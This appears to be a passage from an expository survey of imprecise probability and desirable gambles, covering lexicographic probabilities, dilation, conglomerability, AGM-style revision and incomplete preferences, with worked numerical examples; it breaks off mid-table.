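An agent can have a single probability function without having a complete set of desirable gambles. In an example from Zaffalon and Miranda, two people bet on a fair coin. The first accepts a gamble if its payoffs for heads and tails add up to more than zero. The second accepts those gambles as well as (−1, 1), which loses 1 on heads and wins 1 on tails, and its positive multiples. Both people value every gamble at the average of its two payoffs, so both give heads a probability of 1/2, and they also agree on every conditional probability. But the first person's set is incomplete because it contains neither (−1, 1) nor (1, −1), while the second person's set is complete.

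The two people differ over gambles on the border of the cone, where the lower prevision is exactly zero. There are several ways to treat the border:

- A set is strictly desirable if every gamble in it, other than the positive ones, remains acceptable after the agent pays some small enough fee. It contains the positive gambles and those with L(f) > 0.
- A set of almost desirable gambles includes the whole border. It contains every gamble with L(f) ≥ 0.
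- A general coherent set may include some border gambles and leave out others, as long as it satisfies the axioms.

In the rain example, the border consists of zero and the multiples of (3, −1) and (−1, 2). The following sets all have the same credal set, the interval from 1/4 to 2/3.

| Set | (3.1, −1) | (3, −1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly desirable | in | out | out | out |
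| General, with one border ray | in | in | out | out |
| General, with both rays (the natural extension) | in | in | in | out |
| Almost desirable | in | in | in | in |

A credal set determines the corresponding strictly desirable and almost desirable sets, because a fixed rule settles whether each includes the gambles on the border. These two kinds of set therefore carry the same information as a credal set. The credal set does not determine which border gambles a general coherent set contains, so replacing a general coherent set with its credal set loses that information.

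The loss is slight in the rain example because (3, −1) and (3.1, −1) are nearly the same bet. It is much greater when an event has probability zero, because every gamble that depends only on that event then lies on the border.

### A second layer of belief

Suppose someone is sure that a lost key is in the house (state a), and gives probability zero to the garden (b) and the car (c). The gamble (0, 2, −1) pays nothing if the key is in the house, wins 2 if it is in the garden and loses 1 if it is in the car. Like every gamble that pays nothing in state a, it has an expected value of zero.

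If her set is strictly desirable, she accepts only the positive gambles among these. Suppose she considers what she would believe if the key were not in the house. The relevant gambles are those that pay nothing in state a. She accepts only the positive ones, so her conditional probability for the garden ranges from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it divides zero by zero. The usual rule for credal sets discards the probability functions that assign the new evidence probability zero, but here that leaves none.

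Almost desirability is worse, because under it she accepts every gamble that pays 0 in state a, including (0, −1, −1), which loses 1 if the key is anywhere outside the house. Benavoli and colleagues give a similar two-state example, in which conditioning on an event of probability zero produces a set that contains sure losses.

A general coherent set can include a second layer of belief, which is used only when a gamble's expected value in the first layer is zero. Let the second layer give the garden and the car a probability of 1/2 each. The gamble (0, 2, −1) then has expected value 1/2 in the second layer, so she accepts it. The second layer also makes her conditional beliefs informative. Suppose she buys a ticket on the garden at price μ, and the deal is cancelled if the key is in the house. Her payoff is (0, 1 − μ, −μ), which has expected value 1/2 − μ in the second layer. She therefore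 buys at any price below 1/2 and, by the same reasoning, sells at any price above it. This means that her probability for the garden, given that the key is not in the house, is 1/2.

A sequence of probability functions consulted in this order is called a lexicographic probability. The name comes from the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Her preferences are not Archimedean, because no expected gain under the second function can make up for an expected loss under the first, however small. She refuses (−0.01, 1,000,000, 1,000,000), and although she accepts (0, 2, −1), she will not pay any positive price for it.

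*Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) proves that any lexicographic probability over finitely many states determines a coherent set of desirable gambles, provided that each state has positive probability in at least one layer. Such a set need not be complete. The gamble (0, 1, −1) has expected value zero in both layers, so the owner of the key accepts neither it nor its negative. If a third layer put all its probability on the garden, the owner would accept one of the two.

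*Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) identifies the sets of desirable gambles that come from a single lexicographic probability as those whose complement is also a convex cone, so that two unacceptable gambles never add up to an acceptable one. The natural extension in the rain example fails this test because it contains neither (2, −1) nor (−1, 1.5) but does contain their sum, (1, 0.5), which is positive.

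Representing such a set requires several lexicographic probabilities, just as a credal set needs several ordinary ones. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for finitely many states, each coherent set of desirable gambles corresponds to exactly one suitably convex set of lexicographic probabilities. Their proof replaces the separating hyperplane with a series of hyperplanes, and they show that conditioning gives the same result in either representation. However, the exact numbers in the lower layers can vary without changing which gambles a person accepts. In the coin example, the second person's first layer gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and their second layer favours tails. They accept the same gambles whether the second layer gives tails 0.51 or 0.99.

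An event of probability zero occurs every time a continuous quantity takes a value, so such events are common enough to justify this attention. If temperature and air pressure follow a joint normal distribution, each exact temperature has probability zero, but the distribution of pressure at that temperature is still normal. Zaffalon and Miranda acknowledge that one can handle such cases without general desirability by specifying a separate set of conditional probabilities alongside the credal set. Desirability has the advantage of deriving both from a single set of accepted gambles. Only cases like that of the two people with the fair coin require more than a collection of credal sets.

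### Must every possible event have a positive probability?

Regularity is the requirement that every possible event have a positive probability. Shimony inferred it from the premise behind axiom D1, that a rational agent accepts every positive gamble. If rain has probability zero, a free ticket on rain has an expected value of zero, and de Finetti's theory does not require the agent to take it. Rudolf Carnap and Brian Skyrms later joined Shimony in adding regularity to the theory.

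Regularity is a severe restriction. At most ten states can each have a probability of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can have at least 1/100, and so on. Only countably many states can therefore have positive probability. If a dart can land at any point on a line, there are uncountably many states, and no real-valued probability function is regular.

Zaffalon and Miranda say that desirability lets us keep Shimony's premise without requiring regularity. D1 secures the premise, and they claim that conditioning on events of probability zero also remains informative. That is possible with general coherent sets, as the example of the key shows, but not with sets of strictly desirable gambles, where the free ticket is acceptable but beliefs conditional on such events are vacuous.

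Something like regularity returns in the lower layers. The garden has probability zero in the first layer, but it must have positive probability in a later one, or a free ticket on the garden would be unacceptable. We can also show this with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is infinitesimal, the owner of the key can give the house a probability of 1 − 2ε and the other two places ε each. The gamble (0, 2, −1) then has expected value 2ε − ε = ε, which is positive, and the probability of the garden, given that the key is not in the house, is ε/(2ε) = 1/2.

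Pedersen and Alexander (2025) develop a general theory of this kind in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*. They allow expected values to lie in a number system that extends the reals and may include infinitesimals. A coherent agent that strictly prefers every positive gamble to nothing must then give every possible event a positive probability, though perhaps an infinitesimal one. They prove that any coherent ranking of gambles, even an incomplete one, extends to a complete ranking that such expected values represent. The lower prevision of the free ticket is still zero, because real-valued prices cannot represent an infinitesimal.

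The conflict that Shimony found therefore arises only if acceptance must follow from a single real-valued expectation. An agent can satisfy his premise by using infinitesimal probabilities, by using layers of real-valued probabilities, or by judging the gambles directly. Judging them directly requires the least, since the agent need not assign numbers to events it considers almost impossible.

### What an interval of probabilities means

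The mathematics does not determine why an agent's probability of rain runs from 1/4 to 2/3. The interval may be only a partial report, derived from the agent's answers to two questions. If the agent then accepts the gamble (2, −1), the lower probability rises to 1/3. Walley distinguished exhaustive models, which represent all of an agent's dispositions to bet, from non-exhaustive ones, and thought that most models are non-exhaustive.

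An agent who gives only a partial report of their beliefs may have an exact probability that they have failed to identify, or may have no exact probability at all. Ellsberg's urn, which bears on this question, holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single probability function fits both.

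According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele has argued that these choices are rational only if the beliefs behind them are indeterminate. A person with an exact but unidentified probability would choose in line with some member of the credal set, but no member fits these choices. If the beliefs are indeterminate, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and "not red" exactly 2/3, while blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and "not blue" from 1/3 to 1. Someone who compares bets by their lower previsions will choose as Ellsberg described.

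But this explanation needs a rule of choice that goes beyond desirability. An agent prefers red to blue when it finds the difference between the two bets desirable, but the expected value of that difference ranges from −1/3 to 1/3, so the agent has no preference. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another explanation, which keeps exact probabilities. People may suspect that the urn is rigged, because in everyday life someone who offers a bet may have manipulated the odds. The choices alone do not rule this out, and some experiments have found that people make these choices less often than is usually supposed.

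Kaplan bases his case for indeterminate belief on evidence rather than observed choices. He rejects the advice that an undecided bettor should think harder, because calculation and introspection cannot supply missing evidence, and an exact probability is the wrong ideal when the evidence does not support one. In his view, the agent is undecided because its evidence is inadequate, and it is right to remain undecided.

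This reply seems right about the untested coin, but an interval still leaves out some information about the evidence. Two reliable forecasters might disagree, one putting the chance of rain at 1/4 and the other at 2/3, or a single forecaster might say only that the chance lies between those figures. The evidence is conflicting in the first case and unspecific in the second. But if the agent accepts only the gambles that are favourable at every chance its evidence leaves open, it will have the same prices and the same credal set in both cases.

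The exact endpoints are also questionable. If it is unrealistic to give rain a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.4001, it seems no better to give it a lower probability of exactly 1/4. This objection is serious if the interval is meant to be the belief itself, especially when the evidence is vague and suggests only that the chance is "about" a half. It is weaker if the interval is only a partial report of the agent's beliefs, because 1/4 then records that the agent accepted a bet at three to one, and the agent may well accept less generous odds when offered them.

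## Revising judgements on new evidence

An agent's desirable gambles already include bets that depend on news it has not yet received. Suppose two people agree on a gamble f but cancel the deal unless an event B occurs. Their agreement is itself a gamble, written Bf, which pays what f pays in the states where B occurs and nothing in the others. To condition a coherent set R on B, the agent keeps only the gambles in R that pay nothing outside B:

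R|B = { f in R : f = Bf }

If one ignores the states outside B, these gambles again satisfy D1 to D4, so they determine buying and selling prices in the usual way.

For example, horses a, b and c have run a race, and the agent does not know which won. Its credal set contains the probability functions P = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and Q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and all their weighted averages, so the probability that a won lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The agent considers paying μ for a ticket that pays 1 if a won, with the deal cancelled if c won. The payoffs are (1 − μ, −μ, 0). Their expected value is 0.5 − 0.75μ under P and 0.2 − 0.4μ under Q, and both are positive when μ is below 1/2. The agent therefore buys at any price below 1/2 and, by a similar calculation, sells at any price above 2/3. These two prices are the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a won, given that c lost.

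Bayes' rule gives the same figures, since 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 under P and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 under Q. In general, the expected value of B(f − μ) under P is P(Bf) − μP(B), which is zero when μ = P(Bf)/P(B). That ratio is the expected value of f given B by Bayes' rule. If every function in the credal set gives B a positive probability, the lower prevision of f given B is the smallest such ratio over the set, and the upper prevision is the largest. Otherwise, the conditional prices can depend on the border of the cone, as they did for the lost key.

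### When news widens the interval

The news about the race narrowed the interval, but other news can widen it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin of unknown bias, and hides both results. Let p be the probability that the mystery coin landed heads. The agent has no view about p, so its credal set contains a probability function for every p from 0 to 1, and each function treats the two tosses as independent.

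| | Both heads | Fair heads, mystery tails | Fair tails, mystery heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Bet on fair heads at price 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Same bet, cancelled unless the coins match | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Same bet, cancelled if the coins match | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The fair coin landed heads with probability 1/2, and the coins match with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. If someone then announces that the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes (p/2)/(1/2) = p. If they announce that the coins do not match, it becomes 1 − p. Either way, it can be anything from 0 to 1. This is dilation, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines as the interval for an event widening whichever of the possible observations the agent makes.

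The table shows how this happens with desirable gambles. The bet at price 0.4 has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent accepts it. The version that stands only if the coins match has an expected value of 0.5p − 0.2, which is negative when p is below 0.4. The other version has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.5p, which is negative when p is above 0.6. The agent is therefore committed to the sum of the two versions but to neither one alone.

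Critics find it absurd that an agent can know in advance that it will lose its exact opinion about the fair coin, whatever it hears. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that the original opinion was too precise, the later one too imprecise, or both. A practical worry is that an agent that values bets by their lower previsions might pay up to 0.1 not to hear about the match, because it would refuse the bet after either announcement. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with exact probabilities never has to pay to avoid free evidence.

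The standard reply is that the announcement is evidence about the fair coin. A match is strong evidence for heads if p is 0.9 and for tails if p is 0.1. The agent has no view about p, so it cannot tell whether to raise or lower its probability of heads. To keep that probability at 1/2 after hearing of a match, it would have to assume that p is 1/2, which is the opinion it declined to form. An agent that could confine p to between 0.4 and 0.6 would end up with the same interval for heads, so the width of the new interval comes from what the agent did not know about the mystery coin. This seems a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but it does not remove the practical disadvantage, which depends on how the agent chooses when its judgements do not settle whether to take a bet.

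One could also change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) presents dilation as a reason to study rules that narrow the interval. Under Dempster's rule, for example, the new upper probability of A after learning B is the upper probability of A and B together divided by the upper probability of B. This would not help here, because after a match it gives (1/2)/(1/2) = 1 for both heads and tails, so the interval is still 0 to 1. Such rules can also produce contraction, where the interval shrinks whatever the agent learns, which is no less puzzling than dilation. Gregory Wheeler argues that if one takes avoiding sure loss as fundamental, Dempster's rule and the similar geometric rule are ruled out except in special cases, while conditioning in the theory of lower previsions always preserves coherence.

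### When news changes nothing

An agent with no opinions has a different problem, known as belief inertia. Conditioning its vacuous set on any event B leaves only positive gambles, so the agent's beliefs are just as vacuous after it learns B.

Knowing how the evidence bears on the question does not help the agent much. Suppose it knows that a coin lands heads either 3/4 of the time or 1/4 of the time, but its probability for the 3/4 hypothesis runs from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 3, and ten heads in a row multiply them by 59,049. But the credal set contains all possible odds, and multiplying them all by 59,049 gives the same set. However long the run of heads, some function in the set started with odds so low that it still gives the hypothesis almost no chance.

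The usual remedy is to exclude extreme probabilities, but the speed of learning then depends on the cut-off. If the probability of the 3/4 hypothesis starts between 0.01 and 0.99, ten heads raise its lower limit above 0.998. If it starts between one in a million and 999,999 in a million, the same ten heads raise the lower limit only to about 0.06. An agent without evidence has little basis for preferring either cut-off.

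Another possible reply uses Zaffalon and Miranda's remark that an agent may later act on a more precise model than its conditional one, provided the new model keeps all the conditional commitments. An agent whose commitments were unchanged by conditioning may therefore still accept further bets after seeing the ten heads. But it then learns through a new judgement, on which the conditioning rule gives no guidance. The vacuous set is therefore a poor starting point for learning, even if it accurately represents having no information.

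### An infinite lottery

In the coin example, the whole bet was desirable although neither half was. The reverse cannot happen, because if both halves are desirable, D3 makes their sum desirable. Walley's axiom of conglomerability extends this to partitions, which divide the states into cells so that exactly one cell occurs. A coherent set R is conglomerable for a partition if it satisfies the following condition:

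If Bf is in R or is zero for every cell B, then f is in R or is zero.

D3 guarantees this only for finite partitions, since it only ever adds finitely many gambles.

De Finetti, who discovered the problem, used a lottery that draws a pair of positive integers (m, n) and favours no pair over any other. Suppose the agent learns that m is 5. Only five of the infinitely many possible values of n are 5 or less, so the agent is practically certain that n is greater than m. It would be just as certain of this whatever value of m it learned. But if it learned n instead, it would be just as certain that m is greater, and before it learns either number, it has no reason to expect one rather than the other to be greater.

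Let f be the gamble that wins 1 if n is greater than m and loses 2 otherwise. The agent wants f given any value of m. But before the draw, it thinks n and m are about equally likely to be the greater number, so it wants −f.

D1 to D4 allow this combination. Suppose the agent accepts −f and also, for each m, f called off unless that m is drawn. A finite combination that includes −f involves only finitely many values of m. For any other m, only −f contributes, and it pays 2 when n is 1. A combination without −f has a positive payoff when one of its values of m is drawn and n is greater than 1. So no finite combination is zero or negative everywhere, and the agent avoids partial loss.

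Requiring conglomerability also has a drawback. If the agent satisfies it for the values of m, it must accept f outright. If it also satisfies it for the values of n, it must accept the gamble that wins 1 if n is at most m and loses 2 otherwise. Together these two gambles lose 1 whatever the draw. To avoid this loss while satisfying conglomerability for both partitions, the agent has to stop treating the integers evenly.

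### Present judgements as future commitments

Zaffalon and Miranda defend conglomerability by considering an agent that plans ahead. They start from a distinction they credit to the philosopher Ian Hacking. The set R|B contains what the agent now accepts on the supposition that B occurs, and the set R_B contains what it will accept after B has occurred. D1 to D4 do not connect the two sets.

The agent can connect them by deciding today that R_B will equal R|B for every cell B of the partition. Its future judgements are then present commitments, so they can be checked for consistency with R. Zaffalon and Miranda call this consistency requirement strong temporal coherence, and they proved in 2013 that it is equivalent to the conglomerability of R. In the lottery, these commitments conflict with R. An agent that accepts −f now and commits to accepting f once it learns m has committed to a total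 of zero. If it would also pay 0.1 on each deal, it is certain to lose 0.2.

The argument needs the agent to have good reason to adopt R|B in advance. In 2013 Zaffalon and Miranda assumed that the agent had enough time and resources to make its present model as good as it could. They later replaced this assumption with a weaker one, and now rely on these conditions:

- Perfect information: B is all that the agent learns about the states between now and then, and nothing less.
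- Reliable assessments: the agent's judgements are no stronger than its evidence and its resources, including time, justify.
- Perfect isolation: if the gambles express values as well as beliefs, nothing other than B affects those values in the meantime.

Perfect information is easy to violate. Suppose the person who hid the two coins announces a match only when the fair coin landed heads. An agent that conditions on "the coins match" will misjudge the situation, because the announcement also reveals that the fair coin landed heads. The agent should condition on this person having announced a match, which requires it to have foreseen every announcement the person could make and how they would choose among them. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* likewise holds that one cannot choose an updating rule without making assumptions about how information came to be missing. Zaffalon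 and Miranda accept that perfect information is a real restriction, and they consider it the only one for beliefs.

An agent with imprecise beliefs can always make its assessments reliable by weakening them, if necessary until it has no opinion left. It is less clear that reliability supports the conclusion. An agent may judge carefully in the time available and discover tomorrow, with more time, that it made a mistake. Zaffalon and Miranda allow it to add commitments on further reflection but not to withdraw any, which a cautious agent might want to be able to do. They drop the condition for an agent with exact probabilities, because they hold that Bayes' rule is the only temporally coherent way for such an agent to update. But this assumes that beliefs at different times must cohere. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) lists Goldstein, Hacking and Williamson among those who accept betting arguments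 for coherence at a single time but do not think logical thought requires coherence over time.

Isolation is the condition most likely to fail. In Zaffalon and Miranda's example, someone who has lost money elsewhere becomes more averse to risk, although the loss has nothing to do with the experiment. Isolation is plausible for an hour-long experiment but much less so for a plan that takes years.

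So the argument succeeds for an agent that commits itself to its conditional judgements. Whether every rational agent must do so is still disputed. Zaffalon and Miranda say that an agent with no interest in its future beliefs need not satisfy conglomerability.

### The case for doing without it

Neither de Finetti nor Williams required conglomerability. Anyone who thinks a rational agent may treat all integers alike has a direct reason to reject it, because such an agent violates it in the lottery. A defender of conglomerability can reply that summing infinitely many conditional bets is harmless here, since only one value of m is drawn and the agent settles only one of the bets.

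Requiring conglomerability also creates a mathematical problem. In *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, De Bock (2018) studied how to combine separate models of two unrelated quantities into a joint model that commits the agent to as little as possible. This joint model always exists under Williams's axioms, which leave out conglomerability, but it sometimes does not exist in Miranda and Zaffalon's earlier version, which used Walley's stronger notion of coherence.

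Zaffalon and Miranda argue that conglomerability is useful in practice because it can make inferences much more informative. They cite a model that gives no information about which of two possibilities is true but becomes an exact probability once conglomerability is required. A sceptic could use the same example against them, because it is surprising that a requirement of consistency can turn no opinion at all into an exact one. An agent in that position might well prefer to revisit the judgements that led to it.

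*Imprecise probability trees* takes an intermediate position, requiring conglomerability only for the partitions on which the agent intends to condition. This fits the argument from future commitments fairly well, because an agent has no use for a plan about news it will never receive. An agent that will learn m but never n can satisfy this limited requirement by accepting f outright, and still keep its conditional judgements for both numbers.

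### The sure-thing principle

Savage's sure-thing principle is the same idea applied to preferences. If an agent prefers act a to act b both given that an event occurs and given that it does not, it should prefer a to b. Savage illustrated this with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won the next election, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that Savage's formal postulate involves four acts, while the businessman compares only two, so the story illustrates dominance better than it illustrates the postulate.

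In the theory of desirable gambles, an agent prefers a to b given B when it finds B(a − b) desirable. The principle is then a case of D3 for an event and its complement, and it becomes conglomerability for an infinite partition.

The principle can fail if the agent's choice affects the event. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and a party the night before at 1. Going to the party is better whether she passes (11 instead of 10) or fails (1 instead of 0). But her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she goes out, so studying has an expected value of 9 and the party only 3.

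Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, conclude that the sure-thing principle is not a law of logic and needs some other justification. They relate its failures to Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment can do better than its rival in every group of patients but worse overall. When causes play no part, they derive the principle from temporal coherence and show that it coincides with conglomerability. When causes matter, they derive it from coherence and a condition of causal independence. The student's case violates such a condition because her choice changes her chance of passing.

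### Conditioning as belief revision

The AGM framework, a theory of belief change from logic named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, distinguishes two ways of taking in new information. In expansion, an agent adds the information to its beliefs and draws the consequences. In revision, it may also give up old beliefs to avoid inconsistency. In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) ask whether conditioning is a form of AGM revision.

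In Coussement and colleagues' model, an agent can express indifference by accepting both sides of a bet, and it desires a gamble if it accepts it but refuses to give it away. When the agent learns that an event E has occurred, it becomes indifferent between any two gambles with the same payoffs in E. It then accepts a gamble h if it previously accepted Eh, the gamble that pays h if E occurs and nothing otherwise. If the agent has a fair price for every gamble, this rule agrees with Bayes' rule. If the agent's old judgements are incompatible with conditioning on E, it discards them all and keeps only the new information and what every agent must accept. Coussement and colleagues acknowledge that this step is drastic.

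They translate the eight AGM postulates for revision as follows.

| Postulate | Requirement | Does conditioning satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| BR1 | The revised model is coherent, or else contradictory and closed under inference | yes |
| BR2 | It includes the new information | yes |
| BR3 | It contains nothing that expansion would not | yes |
| BR4 | It contains everything that expansion would, if the news is consistent with the old model | not in general |
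| BR5 | It is consistent if the new information is | yes |
| BR6 | News with the same logical consequences leads to the same model | in spirit |
| BR7 | Revising by two events together adds nothing to revising by one and then expanding by the other | yes |
| BR8 | Revising by two events together also loses nothing, if the other event is consistent with the first revision | not in general |

Conditioning can violate BR4, as a simple bet shows. There are four states, and the agent accepts (−1, 1, −1, 1), an even-money bet that the state is 2 or 4. The probability of 2 or 4 is then between 1/2 and 1. Now the agent learns that the state is 1 or 2. This is consistent with its old model, so BR4 requires it to keep the bet. But the old bet would have been fair if states 1 and 4 had a probability of 1/2 each, and learning that the state is 1 or 2 would then make state 1 certain. After conditioning,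 the probability of state 2 therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent no longer accepts the bet. If the agent instead learns that the state is 3 or 4, the probability of state 4 also ranges from 0 to 1, which makes this a case of dilation.

Coussement and colleagues show that all the postulates hold for classical propositional logic and for exact conditional probabilities, where dilation cannot occur. The failure of BR4 in the imprecise case need not count against conditioning. An agent that obeyed BR4 would have to accept (−1, 1, 0, 0), an even-money bet on state 2 against state 1. It had accepted that bet only together with a bet on state 4 against state 3, and nothing in its original judgement supports accepting it alone.

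## Acts, prizes and incomplete preferences

An agent's choices among gambles that pay in chances of a single prize can show what the agent believes, but not whether it prefers one prize to another. To represent both, Zaffalon and Miranda define a gamble as a bounded function f(ω, x) of a state ω and a prize x. If ω occurs, the agent's chance of winning x changes in proportion to f(ω, x). Axioms D1 to D4 do not change.

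For example, let the states be rain and dry, and the prizes a bicycle and a watch.

| | Bicycle | Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 | −1 |
| Dry | 0 | 1 |

If it rains, an agent that accepts this gamble gains two units of chance of the bicycle and loses one unit of chance of the watch. If it stays dry, the agent gains one unit of chance of the watch. A device that the agent has no reason to think unfair then picks one of the two prizes, and the agent plays the lottery for that prize.

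Mathematically, pairs of states and prizes behave like a larger set of states, so conditioning on a prize is a legitimate calculation. But it does not represent updating on new information, as conditioning on rain does, because an agent cannot learn that a prize, such as a bicycle, is true.

### From preferences to gambles and back

Preferences compare acts. The acts in this theory are conditional horse lotteries, which assign a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of state and prize, again in units of chance. In Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries the numbers must add up to 1 in every state, and here they need not. The zero act assigns 0 to every pair, so it never improves the agent's chance of anything. Zaffalon and Miranda call a preference relation coherent if it satisfies four axioms for all acts p, q and r:

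- A1, worst act: the agent prefers every other act to the zero act.
- A2, irreflexivity: the agent prefers no act to itself.
- A3, transitivity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, it prefers p to r.
- A4, mixture independence: for any α above 0 and at most 1, the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

An optional fifth axiom adds continuity:

- A0, weak Archimedeanity: if the agent prefers p to q, and p is not simply at least as large as q for every pair, then the agent also prefers αp to q for some α strictly between 0 and 1.

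The main theorem is a one-to-one correspondence between coherent preference relations and coherent sets of desirable gambles, in which the agent prefers p to q exactly when it finds p − q desirable. Each axiom for preference relations corresponds to an axiom for sets of desirable gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda proved the theorem for finitely many prizes in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (2017) and extended it to any set of prizes in 2021.

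| Preferences | Gambles | Why they match |
|---|---|---|
| A1, worst act | D1, accepting partial gains | p minus the zero act is p, a positive gamble |
| A2, irreflexivity | D2, avoiding null gain | p − p = 0 |
| A3, transitivity | D3, additivity | (p − q) + (q − r) = p − r |
| A4, mixture independence | D4, positive homogeneity | mixing r into both acts multiplies their difference by α |
| A0, weak Archimedeanity | strict desirability | the agent can give up a little and still want the deal |

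The proof first shows that preference between two acts depends only on their difference. Suppose p − q = r − s, so that p + s = q + r. By A4, the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers ½p + ½s to ½q + ½s. But ½p + ½s is the same act as ½q + ½r, so by A4 again, this holds exactly when the agent prefers r to s. One can therefore put p − q into the set of desirable gambles whenever the agent prefers p to q, because any other pair of acts with the same difference gives the same answer.

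Differences between acts have entries from −1 to 1. Every gamble in that range is a difference p − q, where the act p contains the gamble's gains and the act q contains the sizes of its losses. Scaling by D4 then gives the larger gambles.

Additivity takes one more step, because A3 can only be used to add differences that share a middle act. Suppose the agent prefers p to q and r to s. By A4 it prefers ½p + ½r to ½q + ½r, and ½q + ½r to ½q + ½s. By A3 it then prefers ½p + ½r to ½q + ½s. The difference between these two acts is half of (p − q) + (r − s), and doubling it by D4 gives the full sum.

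The 2017 version used ordinary horse lotteries with an extra worst outcome, "nothing". Because the chances add up to 1, deleting the entry for "nothing" loses no information and leaves a conditional horse lottery. The two formalisms are therefore equivalent when there are finitely many prizes.

Ordinary horse lotteries work poorly with infinitely many prizes. No countably additive probability gives all the prizes an equal chance, and a merely finitely additive one typically gives each single prize a chance of zero, which leaves the agent with little to judge. Conditional horse lotteries avoid this problem because their entries need not form a probability. Still, nobody can build a device that picks a prize evenly from an infinite set. Zaffalon and Miranda concede this but reply that the agent only has to regard the imaginary draw as fair. If "fair" is unclear to the agent, its judgements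 will be more imprecise.

### Telling beliefs from values

If an agent's preferences are complete and continuous, four weights represent them in the example, one for each pair of state and prize. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent prefers the act with the higher weighted sum. Each weight factors in the same way as a joint probability:

Π(ω, x) = Π(ω) Π(x | ω)

Π(ω) is the probability of the state and Π(x | ω) is the utility of the prize in that state. The utilities in each state add up to 1, so a utility function has the same mathematical form as a probability function over prizes, and only the interpretation differs. Zaffalon and Miranda credit the economist Jacques Drèze with this observation in 1971. They use it to apply the methods for imprecise probabilities to imprecise utilities.

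Suppose for now that the weather makes no difference to what the prizes are worth. Let π be the probability of rain and u the utility of the bicycle, so that 1 − u is the utility of the watch. If u is 0.75, a chance of the bicycle is worth three times as much as an equal chance of the watch. Consider three comparisons:

- One unit of chance of each prize if it rains, against the same if it stays dry. The difference in value is π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1, which depends only on belief.
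- A chance of the bicycle in any weather, against an equal chance of the watch in any weather. The difference is u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1, which depends only on value.
- A chance of the bicycle if it stays dry, against an equal chance of the watch if it rains. The difference is (1 − π)u − π(1 − u) = u − π, which depends on both.

Three people can lack preferences in different places:

| | π | u | Rain over dry (2π − 1) | Bicycle over watch (2u − 1) | Bicycle if dry over watch if rain (u − π) |
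|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.4 to 0.2: undecided | 0.5: bicycle | 0.15 to 0.45: bicycle if dry |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.8 | −0.2: dry | −0.1 to 0.6: undecided | 0.05 to 0.4: bicycle if dry |
| Cleo | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 0.2: undecided | −0.1 to 0.6: undecided | −0.15 to 0.5: undecided |

Ana has complete values but incomplete beliefs, Ben has the reverse, and Cleo's beliefs and values are both incomplete. Cleo still has some robust preferences. She prefers a chance of the bicycle if it stays dry to half that chance of the watch if it rains, because the first has higher expected utility for every π and u in her ranges.

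In general, an agent has complete beliefs if, for every non-zero gamble that depends only on the state, it finds either the gamble or its negative desirable. It has complete values if the same holds for gambles that depend only on the prize. The table uses the version in terms of prices, in which each gamble of the relevant kind has a single fair price.

Economists call Ana's case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Truman Bewley developed a theory of it in a 1986 discussion paper, published in a journal in 2002. His agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set.

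Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni later axiomatised both Ana's case and Ben's in *Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* (2013), using a different axiom for each. Zaffalon and Miranda show that one condition covers both. An agent who rejects each of f and g must also reject f + g minus any positive amount. Ana violates this condition for beliefs. She won't pay 0.35 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and she won't sell one for 0.55. But the two deals together are a sure gain of 0.2, which she must accept. Someone with an exact probability always takes at least one of the two deals. The same condition makes values complete when applied to gambles on prizes.

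Someone can have complete beliefs and complete values but still have incomplete preferences. Suppose she gives rain a probability of exactly 1/2 and values the bicycle and the watch equally before she knows the weather. She may still be unsure whether rain would make the bicycle worth less than the watch. If so, she cannot choose between getting the bicycle if it rains and getting the watch if it rains.

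### When the state changes what a prize is worth

Beliefs separate cleanly from values only under state independence, the assumption that each prize has the same utility in every state. In the formula above, this means Π(x | ω) does not depend on ω, so each weight is a probability times a fixed utility. The same condition defines independence for two random quantities.

Now replace the prizes with an umbrella and a pair of sunglasses, and suppose an agent has these weights:

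| | Umbrella | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.05 |
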